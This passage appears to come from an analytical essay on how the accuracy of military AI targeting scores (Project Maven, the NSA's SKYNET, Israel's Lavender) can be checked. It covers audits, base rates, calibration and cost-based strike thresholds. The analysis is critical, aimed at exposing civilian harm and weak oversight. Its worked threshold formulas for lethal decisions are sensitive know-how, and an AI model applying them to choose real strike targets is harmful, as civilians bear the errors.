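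The label may also come from someone who has seen the score. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that users of the Maven Smart System can validate AI-assigned labels. This review can catch mistakes, but the validated labels are poor evidence of accuracy if users tend to agree with the software. In an invented example, 100 people each have a score of 0.73, and 60 are combatants and 40 are civilians. A reviewer finds clear evidence that 27 are civilians and accepts the software's classification of the other 73 as combatants. The score then looks perfectly calibrated, although 13 of those 73 people are civilians.

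### One hundred strikes, thirty of them unresolved

In another invented example, an army carries out 100 strikes, each aimed at one person with a score of 0.73. Investigators confirm that 60 of these people were combatants and 10 were civilians, but cannot establish what the other 30 were. The error rate the army calculates depends on how it treats the unresolved cases.

| Treatment of the 30 unresolved cases | Calculation | Error rate |
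|---|---|---|
| Count them all as combatants | 10 ÷ 100 | 10 per cent |
| Leave them out | 10 ÷ 70 | 14 per cent |
| Count half as civilians | 25 ÷ 100 | 25 per cent |
| Count them all as civilians | 40 ÷ 100 | 40 per cent |

The evidence shows only that between 60 and 90 per cent of the targets were combatants. The score of 0.73 would be exactly right if 13 of the 30 unresolved people were combatants, but much too high if none were and much too low if all were.

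Leaving out the unresolved cases assumes that they resemble the resolved ones, which may not be true. An army can often confirm that a man was a commander from his group's own announcements. When nobody can find anything about a man, the reason may be that he had no connection with the group.

More strikes in the same proportions would not narrow the range. With 10,000 strikes, the error rate could still be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 5 to 50 per cent if the army uses these 100 strikes to estimate how the score performs in general.

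Further investigation narrows the range of possible error rates. Suppose that investigators choose 15 of the 30 unresolved cases at random, resolve them all, and find nine combatants and six civilians. The error rate must now be between 16 and 31 per cent. Because the choice was random, they can also estimate that about 12 of the original 30 were civilians, which would make the error rate 22 per cent. They could not make that estimate if they had chosen the 15 easiest cases.

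### Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders don't have the scores, so they have to work with data on strikes and casualties. The most direct attempt at such a check concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using software to find objects in drone video and later produced the Maven Smart System. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The Intercept also published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The analysis divides the strikes at December 2017, when the software reached Baledogle airbase, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project.

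The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the article. The last row follows from the first two.

| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
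| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also weak evidence that the risk changed, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap of roughly this size in about one comparison in four.

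Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and less senior officers could approve strikes. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot and strike analyst who served there in 2018 described "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes" and said that strikes in Africa had to pass fewer checks than strikes in Afghanistan.

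It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the labels flickered on and off and the software picked up everything. A Maven contractor later persuaded the analysts to try it again. The two years "after Maven" therefore include a period when the software had little or no influence on strikes.

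Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers people who claim it did, but the comparison does not show that Maven increased harm either. The Intercept named the other changes and said the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI made firm conclusions almost impossible. Palantir responded that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", without addressing the figures. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

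Combatant scores cannot be checked for calibration using casualty totals, even if the totals are perfectly accurate. In a hypothetical case, two forces each strike 100 men scored 0.73. The first force's scores are exactly right, so 27 of the men are civilians, but it bombs them at home and kills two civilian bystanders in each strike, for a total of 227 civilian deaths. The second force's scores are far too high, and 50 of the men are civilians. It uses small weapons on empty roads and kills no bystanders, so it kills fewer civilians in total despite having worse scores. Casualty totals also leave out people who were not targeted because their scores fell below the threshold for a strike.

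Even when a death is well documented, it can be unclear whether software helped to choose the target. In February 2024 an American strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. An official at Central Command said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed him. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that when Airwars asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that the targeting had used AI, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. Even if software did identify the car as a target, that identification may have been correct, because al-Rawi was outside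 the car. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

### Published accuracy figures

Tests of the software would be better evidence, but the public accounts of them give little detail. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item about a Bloomberg report, gives the best-known comparison. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. The item does not give the number of objects or the test conditions, and it does not specify whether the other 40 per cent were real objects Maven missed or labels it got wrong.

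Other figures are hard to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus, drawing on Manson, writes that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. The newsletter attributes Maven's difficulties to training data dominated by deserts, while Airwars reports that accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in the desert, where weather can quickly change the landscape. These figures could all be correct if they come from different versions and tests. None of them measures how accurately a system identifies combatants or how its accuracy compares with its confidence.

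One public comparison of confidence with accuracy comes from a different system, an experimental program for recognising missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test. The developers had trained the program on slanting views of a single missile, then tested it on nearly vertical views of several. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 per cent. The testers could measure this gap because they knew where the missiles were. The figures are Simpson's recollection of one test, with no sample size, but rounding cannot explain a difference of 65 points.

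### Checks an army could run

Any later check requires a record of every score, including those below the threshold, with the date, software version, input data, threshold in force and human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, argues that defence contracts should require tamper-proof logs of sensor and model inputs. The raw material may already exist. Manson told Hendrix that people had suggested to her that these systems could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data. The objection is that such an archive would show an enemy who was under surveillance and how, and would hold private data on thousands of civilians. An inspector outside the chain of command could keep the archive and release only totals, but an army may also be reluctant to create evidence for a future trial.

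Blind review would keep analysts from simply following the score. Reviewers would receive files without the score or the software's verdict, and files on flagged people would be mixed with files on others. Two reviewers would judge each file separately, and could answer "unresolved". If each reviewer spent two hours on each of 600 files, the work would take 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks of analyst time, when the army has few analysts to spare. Reviewers may also guess who was flagged, since a thick file suggests that somebody was already suspicious. And if they rely on the same wrongly attributed phone as the software, they will repeat its mistake, so some of the evidence has to come from other sources, such as captured payrolls.

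Random audits of people who scored below the threshold would help fill in the missing half of the data, but auditors would learn much more about scores near the threshold than about very low ones. Suppose that 400 of the 600 missed combatants in the invented population are among 2,000 people who scored just under the threshold, and the other 200 are scattered among the remaining 95,620. A random sample of 300 from the first group would include about 60 combatants, enough to estimate the group's total as 400, give or take 90. A sample of 300 from the second group would probably include none, and that group could then still contain up to about 950 combatants.

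Investigating these people for the audit does some harm, even though it doesn't involve attacking them. It diverts drones and analysts to people whom the army has little reason to suspect, and intrudes on the lives of many civilians. Asking a man's neighbours about him could reveal the army's interest and put him in danger, but investigators who avoid such questions will leave more cases unresolved.

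In a silent trial, the software scores people as usual, but nobody who chooses targets can see the scores. The army compares the scores with what it later learns. Neither the choice of targets nor the labels can then depend on the score, although the army will still learn most about the people it already suspected. Commanders may object to withholding a tool that they think could save their soldiers' lives. Confirming outcomes may also take so long that by then the engineers have replaced the model or the setting has changed. Maven's team could have run such a trial during the early months in Somalia, when the operators were ignoring the software anyway, by storing its detections and checking them against what the analysts found.

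*Algorithmic Fratricide* also proposes showing the calibration error next to the score, as in "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". Taken literally, that range extends to 107%, which is impossible for a probability, and an army could not know the size of the error without first running checks like these. A more useful display would show how many of the last 300 people with similar scores proved to be combatants, how many proved to be civilians, and how many remain unresolved.

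The same counts could be published after a delay. An army could object that even totals help the enemy, since an armed group could infer from a high miss rate that its disguises work. Omitting the features and locations would reduce that risk but not remove it. For now the public gets far less information, and Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Manson argues that outsiders need concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable to judge whether the military is moving too fast.

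## What do the published error figures for SKYNET and Lavender show?

SKYNET and Lavender both score people, but their public error figures are of different kinds. Leaked slides give a false positive rate and a miss rate for SKYNET, while journalists have reported a precision of about 90 per cent for Lavender. Converting one kind of figure to the other requires the number of real targets, which is a guess in both cases.

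### Seven couriers and 100,000 random phones

In 2012 the NSA was using SKYNET to look for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, starting from the phones of "a handful" of known couriers. The slides reproduced in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) mention 80 features of phone use and travel. An accompanying article (The Intercept, 2015) lists some of the behaviour that counted as suspicious, such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, receiving calls but never making them, and overnight trips.

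The analysts had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards that belonged to couriers. They set one pair aside, trained the program on the other six and on randomly drawn phones, and then compared the score of the pair they had set aside with the scores of 100,000 random phones. They repeated this until they had set aside each pair once. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

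The first version compared each phone with the average profile of the known couriers. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, it also flagged 20 per cent of the random phones. A random forest, which counts the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18 per cent. To get more training examples, the analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. This lowered the false alarm rate to 0.008 per cent. The analysts fixed the miss rate at 50 per cent throughout. According to one slide, very low false alarm rates are possible "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

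The extra examples have unreliable labels, because a report about a courier may also contain the phone numbers of his landlord and his cousins. If analysts keep only the numbers whose owners travel a lot, the program will learn to associate frequent travel with couriers.

### From 0.008 per cent to 4,400 phones

The NSA ran SKYNET on about 55 million phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* calculates that a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would mean about 99,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.008 per cent would mean 4,400. The number of real couriers is not public, so the table uses assumed totals of 100 and 1,000, of whom the program finds half.

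| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision with 100 couriers | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 per cent | 99,000 | 0.05 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 0.008 per cent | 4,400 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |

If Pakistan had 100 couriers, the better version would flag 50 of their phones and 4,400 others. Half of the flagged phones would belong to couriers only if the country had 8,800 of them.

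A false alarm here is a flagged phone that does not belong to a courier, so its owner could still be a Taliban commander. Not every courier is a lawful target, either. The figures count phones, not people, so a man with three phones could appear three times.

### What a sample of seven can support

With only seven couriers, the miss rate cannot be exactly 50 per cent unless the analysts interpolated. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate is 10 to 82 per cent if the program missed three couriers, and 18 to 90 per cent if it missed four.

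The false alarm rate is just as fragile, because it depends on a threshold set by the couriers' scores. Catching half of the seven couriers means setting the threshold at roughly the fourth-ranked courier's score, and the false alarm rate is the share of random phones that score above it. Seven different couriers could have produced a very different threshold. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the median score of all couriers would have to run from the lowest of the seven scores to the highest.

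Even at a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent is based on only eight of the 100,000 random phones. Allowing for chance in that count, the estimate of 4,400 false alarms among the 55 million phones becomes a range of about 1,900 to 8,700. Some of the eight might also be couriers' phones. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the random 100,000 would include about two of them, and the program would probably flag one.

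Another measure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when the analysts added the extra examples. It divides one by each courier's place in the ranking and averages the results, so higher is better. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14, while the false alarm rate improved more than twentyfold. Seven couriers would produce a value of about 1/14 if one ranked second and the other six ranked far down the list. With so few couriers, one person's rank can determine whether a change looks like an improvement.

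The best-known criticism of the test comes from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who told Ars Technica that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it used for training. According to the slides, the analysts removed each courier from the training data before scoring him, which answers part of this criticism. It is less clear whether they used the same random phones for training and testing. If they did, the reported false alarm rate is too low, because a random forest fits its training examples unusually well.

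Holding out one courier is also an easier test than finding an unknown one. The seven pairs may belong to fewer than seven people, and couriers from the same network may travel alike. According to one slide, groups of couriers "mostly stay together" when a program sorts phones by all 80 features. A courier from an unknown network might look quite different.

The error rates also depended on the comparison group. In early experiments with the average-profile method, the false alarm and miss rates were equal, at between 10 and 20 per cent. The method did "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had appeared in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

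### Leads or targets?

A program with a precision of 1 per cent can still be good at finding leads. If 100 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers, an analyst who picks phones at random will find a courier once in 550,000 tries, compared with once in 89 among the flagged phones. An intelligence agency can reasonably investigate 89 phones to find one courier, but a force that attacked the owners of the flagged phones would hit 88 other people for each courier.

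The analysts checked how many of the highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500 and six in the top 100, where a random 100 phones would have contained 0.13 on average. They concluded that they were "on the right track". The overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the NSA watches people for many reasons. According to The Intercept, the names visible on the slide included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

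The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. Zaidan probably did travel and make calls much as a courier does, because his job was to meet the same people, and SKYNET measured only that resemblance. The claim that he belonged to al-Qaeda seems to have come from elsewhere, since he already had a number on a terrorist watch list. Critics have nonetheless treated the case as SKYNET's most embarrassing mistake.

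Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET may have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, "possibly resulting in their untimely demise". The slides do not support the claim about deaths, because they describe preliminary results and do not connect any score with a strike. Couriers are also more useful to an intelligence agency alive, and the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is much more likely that analysts combined this kind of analysis with other intelligence. Zaidan sued the American government because he believed he was on a kill list. A federal court dismissed his claim in 2018 because he alleged nothing that connected SKYNET's list with one.

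Some reasons for suspicion remain. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's results. Just Security also points out that using a program as one source among several does not remove its errors, and that doubt can enter at many stages before a strike. A man might be put under surveillance because of his score, and the analyst watching him would then already have a reason to see his travels as suspicious. The slides do not show how often this happened, if it happened at all.

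### The Lavender audit

The 90 per cent figure for Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described how the army had used the program in Gaza. In earlier wars, the list of human targets contained only a few dozen senior men, so officers were able to build the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the list to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. One senior officer, identified as B., said the army did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

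Officers at first used Lavender, which rates people from 1 to 100, only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found its selections 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people. The officers said the only remaining check on a junior target's identity was to make sure the target was male. This check could catch some mistakes, but not a civilian man marked in error.

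The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it used no artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", that Lavender was a database and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that its directives required analysts to examine every target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) contrasts the two accounts.

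Some of the disagreement may be about words, since a database can contain ratings and a list of suspects is not a list of confirmed operatives. Both accounts of human checking could also be accurate if officers under pressure did not follow the directives. But the army's denial that it uses any system to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool for finding new terrorists. Abraham quotes him as saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the army's version.

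Outside confirmation is limited. According to Dawn, a White House spokesman said in April 2024 that the United States had not verified the investigation. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* notes that the Israeli military had not answered detailed questions the organization sent that May. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems. It supports the claim that the army used predictive scores, but not the audit figure specifically.

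Later reporting has added testimony and cases but no second audit, and none of the accounts described here gives a new error rate. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that a Mr Obeid blames AI-generated information for the strike that killed his family. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say Lavender learned from positive and unlabelled examples, and argue that its use broke international law. The interview also mentions *Naza*, a September 2026 documentary in which Israeli soldiers describe the army's methods.

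The older figures have changed slightly in later accounts. Abraham wrote that Lavender marked "as many as 37,000" people, and B. described this as a peak. A later legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point gives the figure as "at least 37,000".

### What 90 per cent was a percentage of

The audit sampled only people whom Lavender had selected, so it measured precision but not the miss rate. If the sample contained 300 people and 270 passed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the precision would be about 86 to 93 per cent.

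If the 90 per cent figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would be wrongly marked. The interval of 86 to 93 per cent gives a range of about 2,600 to 5,200. The 3,700 would be roughly 0.16 per cent of Gaza's population of about 2.3 million, excluding the 33,300 people correctly marked.

This implied false positive rate is almost the same as the 0.18 per cent in the SKYNET slides, but precision is 90 per cent for Lavender and at most 0.5 per cent for that version of SKYNET, even assuming there were 1,000 couriers. The difference comes from the base rates. If Lavender correctly marked 33,300 people, at least 1.4 per cent of Gaza's residents were targets of the kind it was meant to find, whereas 1,000 couriers would account for one phone in 55,000.

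The 3,700 figure counts people Lavender marked, and it is not known how many of them the army attacked. It also excludes anyone else in their homes. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

The audit also compared Lavender's selections with the judgement of analysts, who could be wrong. Ynetnews describes the check as random sampling and "confirmation of its predictions". Lavender had selected everyone in the sample, so the reviewers may well have known how it had classified each person. In an invented example, reviewers confirm 270 of 300 people as operatives, but 27 of those 270 are civilians, and three of the 30 they reject are operatives. The audit precision would be 90 per cent, but 246 of the 300 are operatives, so the true precision is 82 per cent.

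A check of this kind would also miss many cases of mistaken identity. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. A reviewer who asked whether the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas could correctly answer yes. The share of strikes aimed at the wrong person could therefore be well above 10 per cent even if the audit made no mistakes.

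### Hamas, or its military wing?

Abraham's investigation describes the 90 per cent figure in one passage as the accuracy of identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but in another it says the remaining 10 per cent "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". These claims differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. Woodcock describes the score as the probability of "membership in or closeness to militant groups", which also leaves unclear whether it measures membership of the military wing or a looser affiliation.

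Suppose reviewers checked 300 files and counted 270 as correct because the people in them had some affiliation with Hamas. If 30 of those 270 were police officers or civil defence workers, only 240 belonged to the military wing. Accuracy would then be 90 per cent counting any affiliation with Hamas, but 80 per cent counting only the military wing. Across 37,000 people, the narrower definition would raise the number wrongly marked from 3,700 to 7,400. The figure of 30 is invented, and the real one is not public.

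The training data had the same problem. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. The source objected mainly to the effect on other civilians. Civil defence workers communicate much as other civilians do, so a program that learns from their phone records will give higher scores to civilians with similar habits. If the reviewers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some of these mistakes as correct identifications.

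The officers said that Lavender also sometimes flagged people by mistake, including militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a device that had once belonged to one. Another source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who has left the group, counts as an operative.

### When the bar moves

A precision measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at officers to bring more. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also pressed for more, according to an Israeli newspaper's account cited in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). At a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why there had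 not been 5,000. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, including buildings as well as people.

The next table is a made-up example. It assumes the best case for Lavender, that its ratings are perfectly calibrated, and ends at the reported peak of 37,000 people.

| Rating | People | Operatives | Share in this band | Precision if the bar is at the bottom of this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
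| 90 to 100 | 12,000 | 11,640 | 97 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 80 to 89 | 4,000 | 3,440 | 86 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 70 to 79 | 4,000 | 2,920 | 73 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 60 to 69 | 7,000 | 4,480 | 64 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 50 to 59 | 10,000 | 5,400 | 54 per cent | 75 per cent |

With the threshold at 70, the program marks 20,000 people, and an audit finds 90 per cent precision. But that figure is an average over everyone marked, and most of them score far above 70. Of the people rated in the seventies, only 73 per cent are operatives. An officer who applied the 90 per cent figure to a man rated 73 would put the chance of a mistake at 10 per cent, when it is about 27 per cent.

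If the army then lowers the bar to 50, the program marks 37,000 people, of whom 9,120 are not operatives. Applying the old 10 per cent error rate to the new total would give only 3,700. The error rate is highest among the newly added people, 42 per cent of whom are not operatives. The army would attack these people on a day when it had run out of higher-rated targets.

The army reportedly did its audit about two weeks into the war, and the list grew and shrank afterwards. Abraham doesn't give the rating needed to get on the list at the time of the audit or when the list was longest, so nobody outside the army can tell whether the 90 per cent accuracy figure ever applied to a list of 37,000.

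The army also changed its definition of an operative. B. recalled periods when the definition was broader and the machine began to bring up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". A new definition changes which answers count as correct, so the old audit does not measure the accuracy of the new list, even if every rating stays the same.

Officers could also add people, without any new check on accuracy, to a system that tracked targets to their homes. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 new targets one day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later called this a serious decision, and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

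## How should the threshold for action be set?

A force that uses a combatant score to decide whether to attack a man may kill a civilian or spare a combatant who goes on to fight. The standard way to choose a threshold is to assign a number to the harm of each mistake and take the action with the lower expected harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for machine learning.

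Let *p* be a calibrated score. The man is a civilian with probability 1 − *p*, so attacking him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false attack). Leaving him alone has an expected cost of *p* × C(missed combatant). Attacking is the cheaper choice if

(1 − *p*) × C(false attack) < *p* × C(missed combatant),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false attack) ÷ [C(false attack) + C(missed combatant)].

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The formula also gives the ratio that a given threshold implies.

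| Threshold | How many times as bad a wrongful attack is as a missed combatant |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

If the scores are well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 people scored 0.73 are combatants and 27 are civilians. A force that sets its threshold at 0.73 is treating the harm of attacking one civilian as equal to the benefit of attacking about 2.7 combatants, so it has no reason to prefer attacking all 100 people to attacking none of them. Small changes in the threshold affect this ratio greatly near the top of the scale. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the ratio from 19 to 99, more than fivefold.

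This version of the formula assumes that a correct attack does no harm, but a strike on a combatant can also kill bystanders. In an invented example, a wrongful attack does 27 units of harm and missing a combatant does 10, so the threshold is 0.73. If the strike will also do 5 units of harm to bystanders, whether or not the target is a combatant, a wrongful attack does 32 units of harm and a correct one prevents only 5 on balance. The threshold rises to 32 ÷ 37, or 0.86. With 10 units of harm to bystanders, no score would justify the strike. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when the consequences of errors differ from case to case, each case needs its own threshold. An army that uses the same threshold for a courier alone on a road and a courier at home with his family treats the two strikes as equally harmful.

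### Who could set the costs

A government could use its rules of engagement to fix how much weight a wrongful attack gets relative to a missed combatant, or a commander could decide this before each operation. If neither does, an engineer may decide it by accident. Many programs choose whichever of two labels scores above 0.50, and in targeting that default would give the two errors equal weight.

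In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces set a comparable number, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which limited the civilian deaths they would accept in a strike. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, such values remain controversial, partly because they rank some lives above others. These values limit harm to bystanders but do not address the chance that the target himself is a civilian.

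An officer who sets a threshold of 0.95 to minimise total expected harm is treating the killing of a civilian as 19 times as bad as missing a combatant. But another officer may choose 0.95 because she believes that attacking someone is forbidden unless she is nearly certain he is a combatant, and 0.95 is her standard of near certainty. She need not think that missing 20 combatants would be worse than killing one civilian. Many people object to trading lives at an exchange rate, and the usual reply is that every threshold below 1 allows some wrongful attacks, so refusing to name the ratio only hides it. The second officer's reasoning weakens that reply, because she can set a threshold without accepting any such ratio.

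The formula comes from fields where the trade-off is easier to defend. Doctors use it to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill, and the same patient bears the harm of needless treatment or of going untreated. In targeting, civilians bear the harm of a mistaken attack, while other people receive the benefit of attacking.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that people struggle to say how bad they consider each kind of error. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review a study in which 28 health workers in Rwanda said how likely tuberculosis had to be before they would treat it. Their intuitive threshold was 52.5 per cent, which implies that needless treatment is about as bad as a missed case. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8 per cent, which implies that a missed case is about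 35 times as bad. Including cost and regret raised the calculated figure to 11.9 per cent. The gap may arise because doctors feel worse about a death they cause than about one they fail to prevent. An army might likewise get a very different threshold if it asked its commanders how much worse one error is than the other, instead of asking them for the threshold itself.

The harm from missing a combatant is also easy to overstate. An army that leaves a man alone tonight may be able to reach him again next week, so the harm is often only the harm of a delay.

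### A threshold is not an error rate

As with the invented Lavender ratings, the scores in this invented list are perfectly calibrated, and a threshold of 0.73 does not mean that 27 per cent of the people above it are civilians.

| Score | People | Expected civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 125 |
| All above 0.73 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 0.60 | 600 | 240 |
| All, with the threshold lowered to 0.60 | 1,600 | 420 |

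With the threshold at 0.73, the expected error rate is 18 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 adds 600 people and raises the overall rate to about 26 per cent, but the error rate among the people added is 40 per cent.

The decision to add people to the list should depend on the error rate among those people alone. Suppose a commander accepts the ratio of 2.7 and so tolerates an error rate of up to 27 per cent. The longer list's average error rate, 26 per cent, is within that limit. But if each combatant attacked counts as 1 and each civilian as −2.7, the original list is worth 820 − 180 × 2.7 = 334, and the extra 600 people are worth 360 − 240 × 2.7 = −288. Adding them would therefore remove most of the benefit, which the average error rate does not show.

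Statisticians call the error rate at a given score the local false discovery rate. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) argue that it is a better guide to individual decisions than the average error rate across a list. They reran well-known simulations of a standard method for drawing up shortlists. In some settings the average error stayed within 5 per cent, but the last item on the list was false more than 30 per cent of the time. They also argue that anyone whose break-even point is a 10 per cent error rate should never accept a list with an average error of 10 per cent, because it would be worth no more than an empty list.

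### Quotas

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) explains that a cost-based threshold depends only on the costs, so it stays the same whatever data arrive. A quota instead fixes the number of targets, and the threshold is set at whatever level yields that number.

Suppose the force works through the invented list from the top at 200 people a day, and no new names arrive. The error rate is 5 per cent on the first day, 15 on the second, 20 on the third, 25 on the fourth and fifth, and 40 from the sixth to the eighth. The daily total stays at 200 strikes, so it does not reflect this increase. A threshold of 0.73 would end the attacks after the fifth day.

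A maximum number of strikes is less dangerous than a minimum. If a force has only enough aircraft for 100 strikes a day, it can select the 100 people with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer exceed the threshold set by weighing the consequences of errors. A requirement for at least 100 strikes can lower the cutoff below that threshold, as reportedly happened with Lavender on days when targets ran short. RUSI also names pressure to produce and approve large numbers of targets as a likely reason for hurried human checks, so a quota may weaken the review while also admitting people with lower scores.

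### Setting a ceiling on errors from test data

The reasoning so far assumes that the scores are calibrated. If an army does not know whether about 73 per cent of the people scored 0.73 are combatants, it cannot apply the cost formula directly. A cost-based threshold also gives no explicit control over the error rate, as the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out.

The Neyman-Pearson approach caps the rate of the more serious error and then makes the other error as rare as possible. In targeting, the cap would apply to the false positive rate. The method uses only the order of the scores, so they need not be probabilities.

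To apply it, the army needs the scores of known civilians whose data played no part in training. With 1,000 of them and a ceiling of 5 per cent, the obvious threshold is one that 50 of them exceed. Tong, Feng and Li tested this kind of rule on 1,000 simulated data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). In about half of them, the true error rate was above the ceiling because the sample happened to contain too few high-scoring cases. Their own method sets a higher threshold to keep the chance of breaking the ceiling small. If that chance may be at most 5 per cent, only 38 of the 1,000 civilians may exceed the threshold.

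The method also needs a minimum number of known civilians:

*n* ≥ log(allowed chance of breaking the ceiling) ÷ log(1 − ceiling).

If the tolerated share of civilians scoring above the threshold is 5 per cent, and the tolerated chance of exceeding that share is also 5 per cent, the sample must include at least 59 civilians. With 59, the threshold is the highest score among them, and the chance that more than 5 per cent of all civilians score above it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent.

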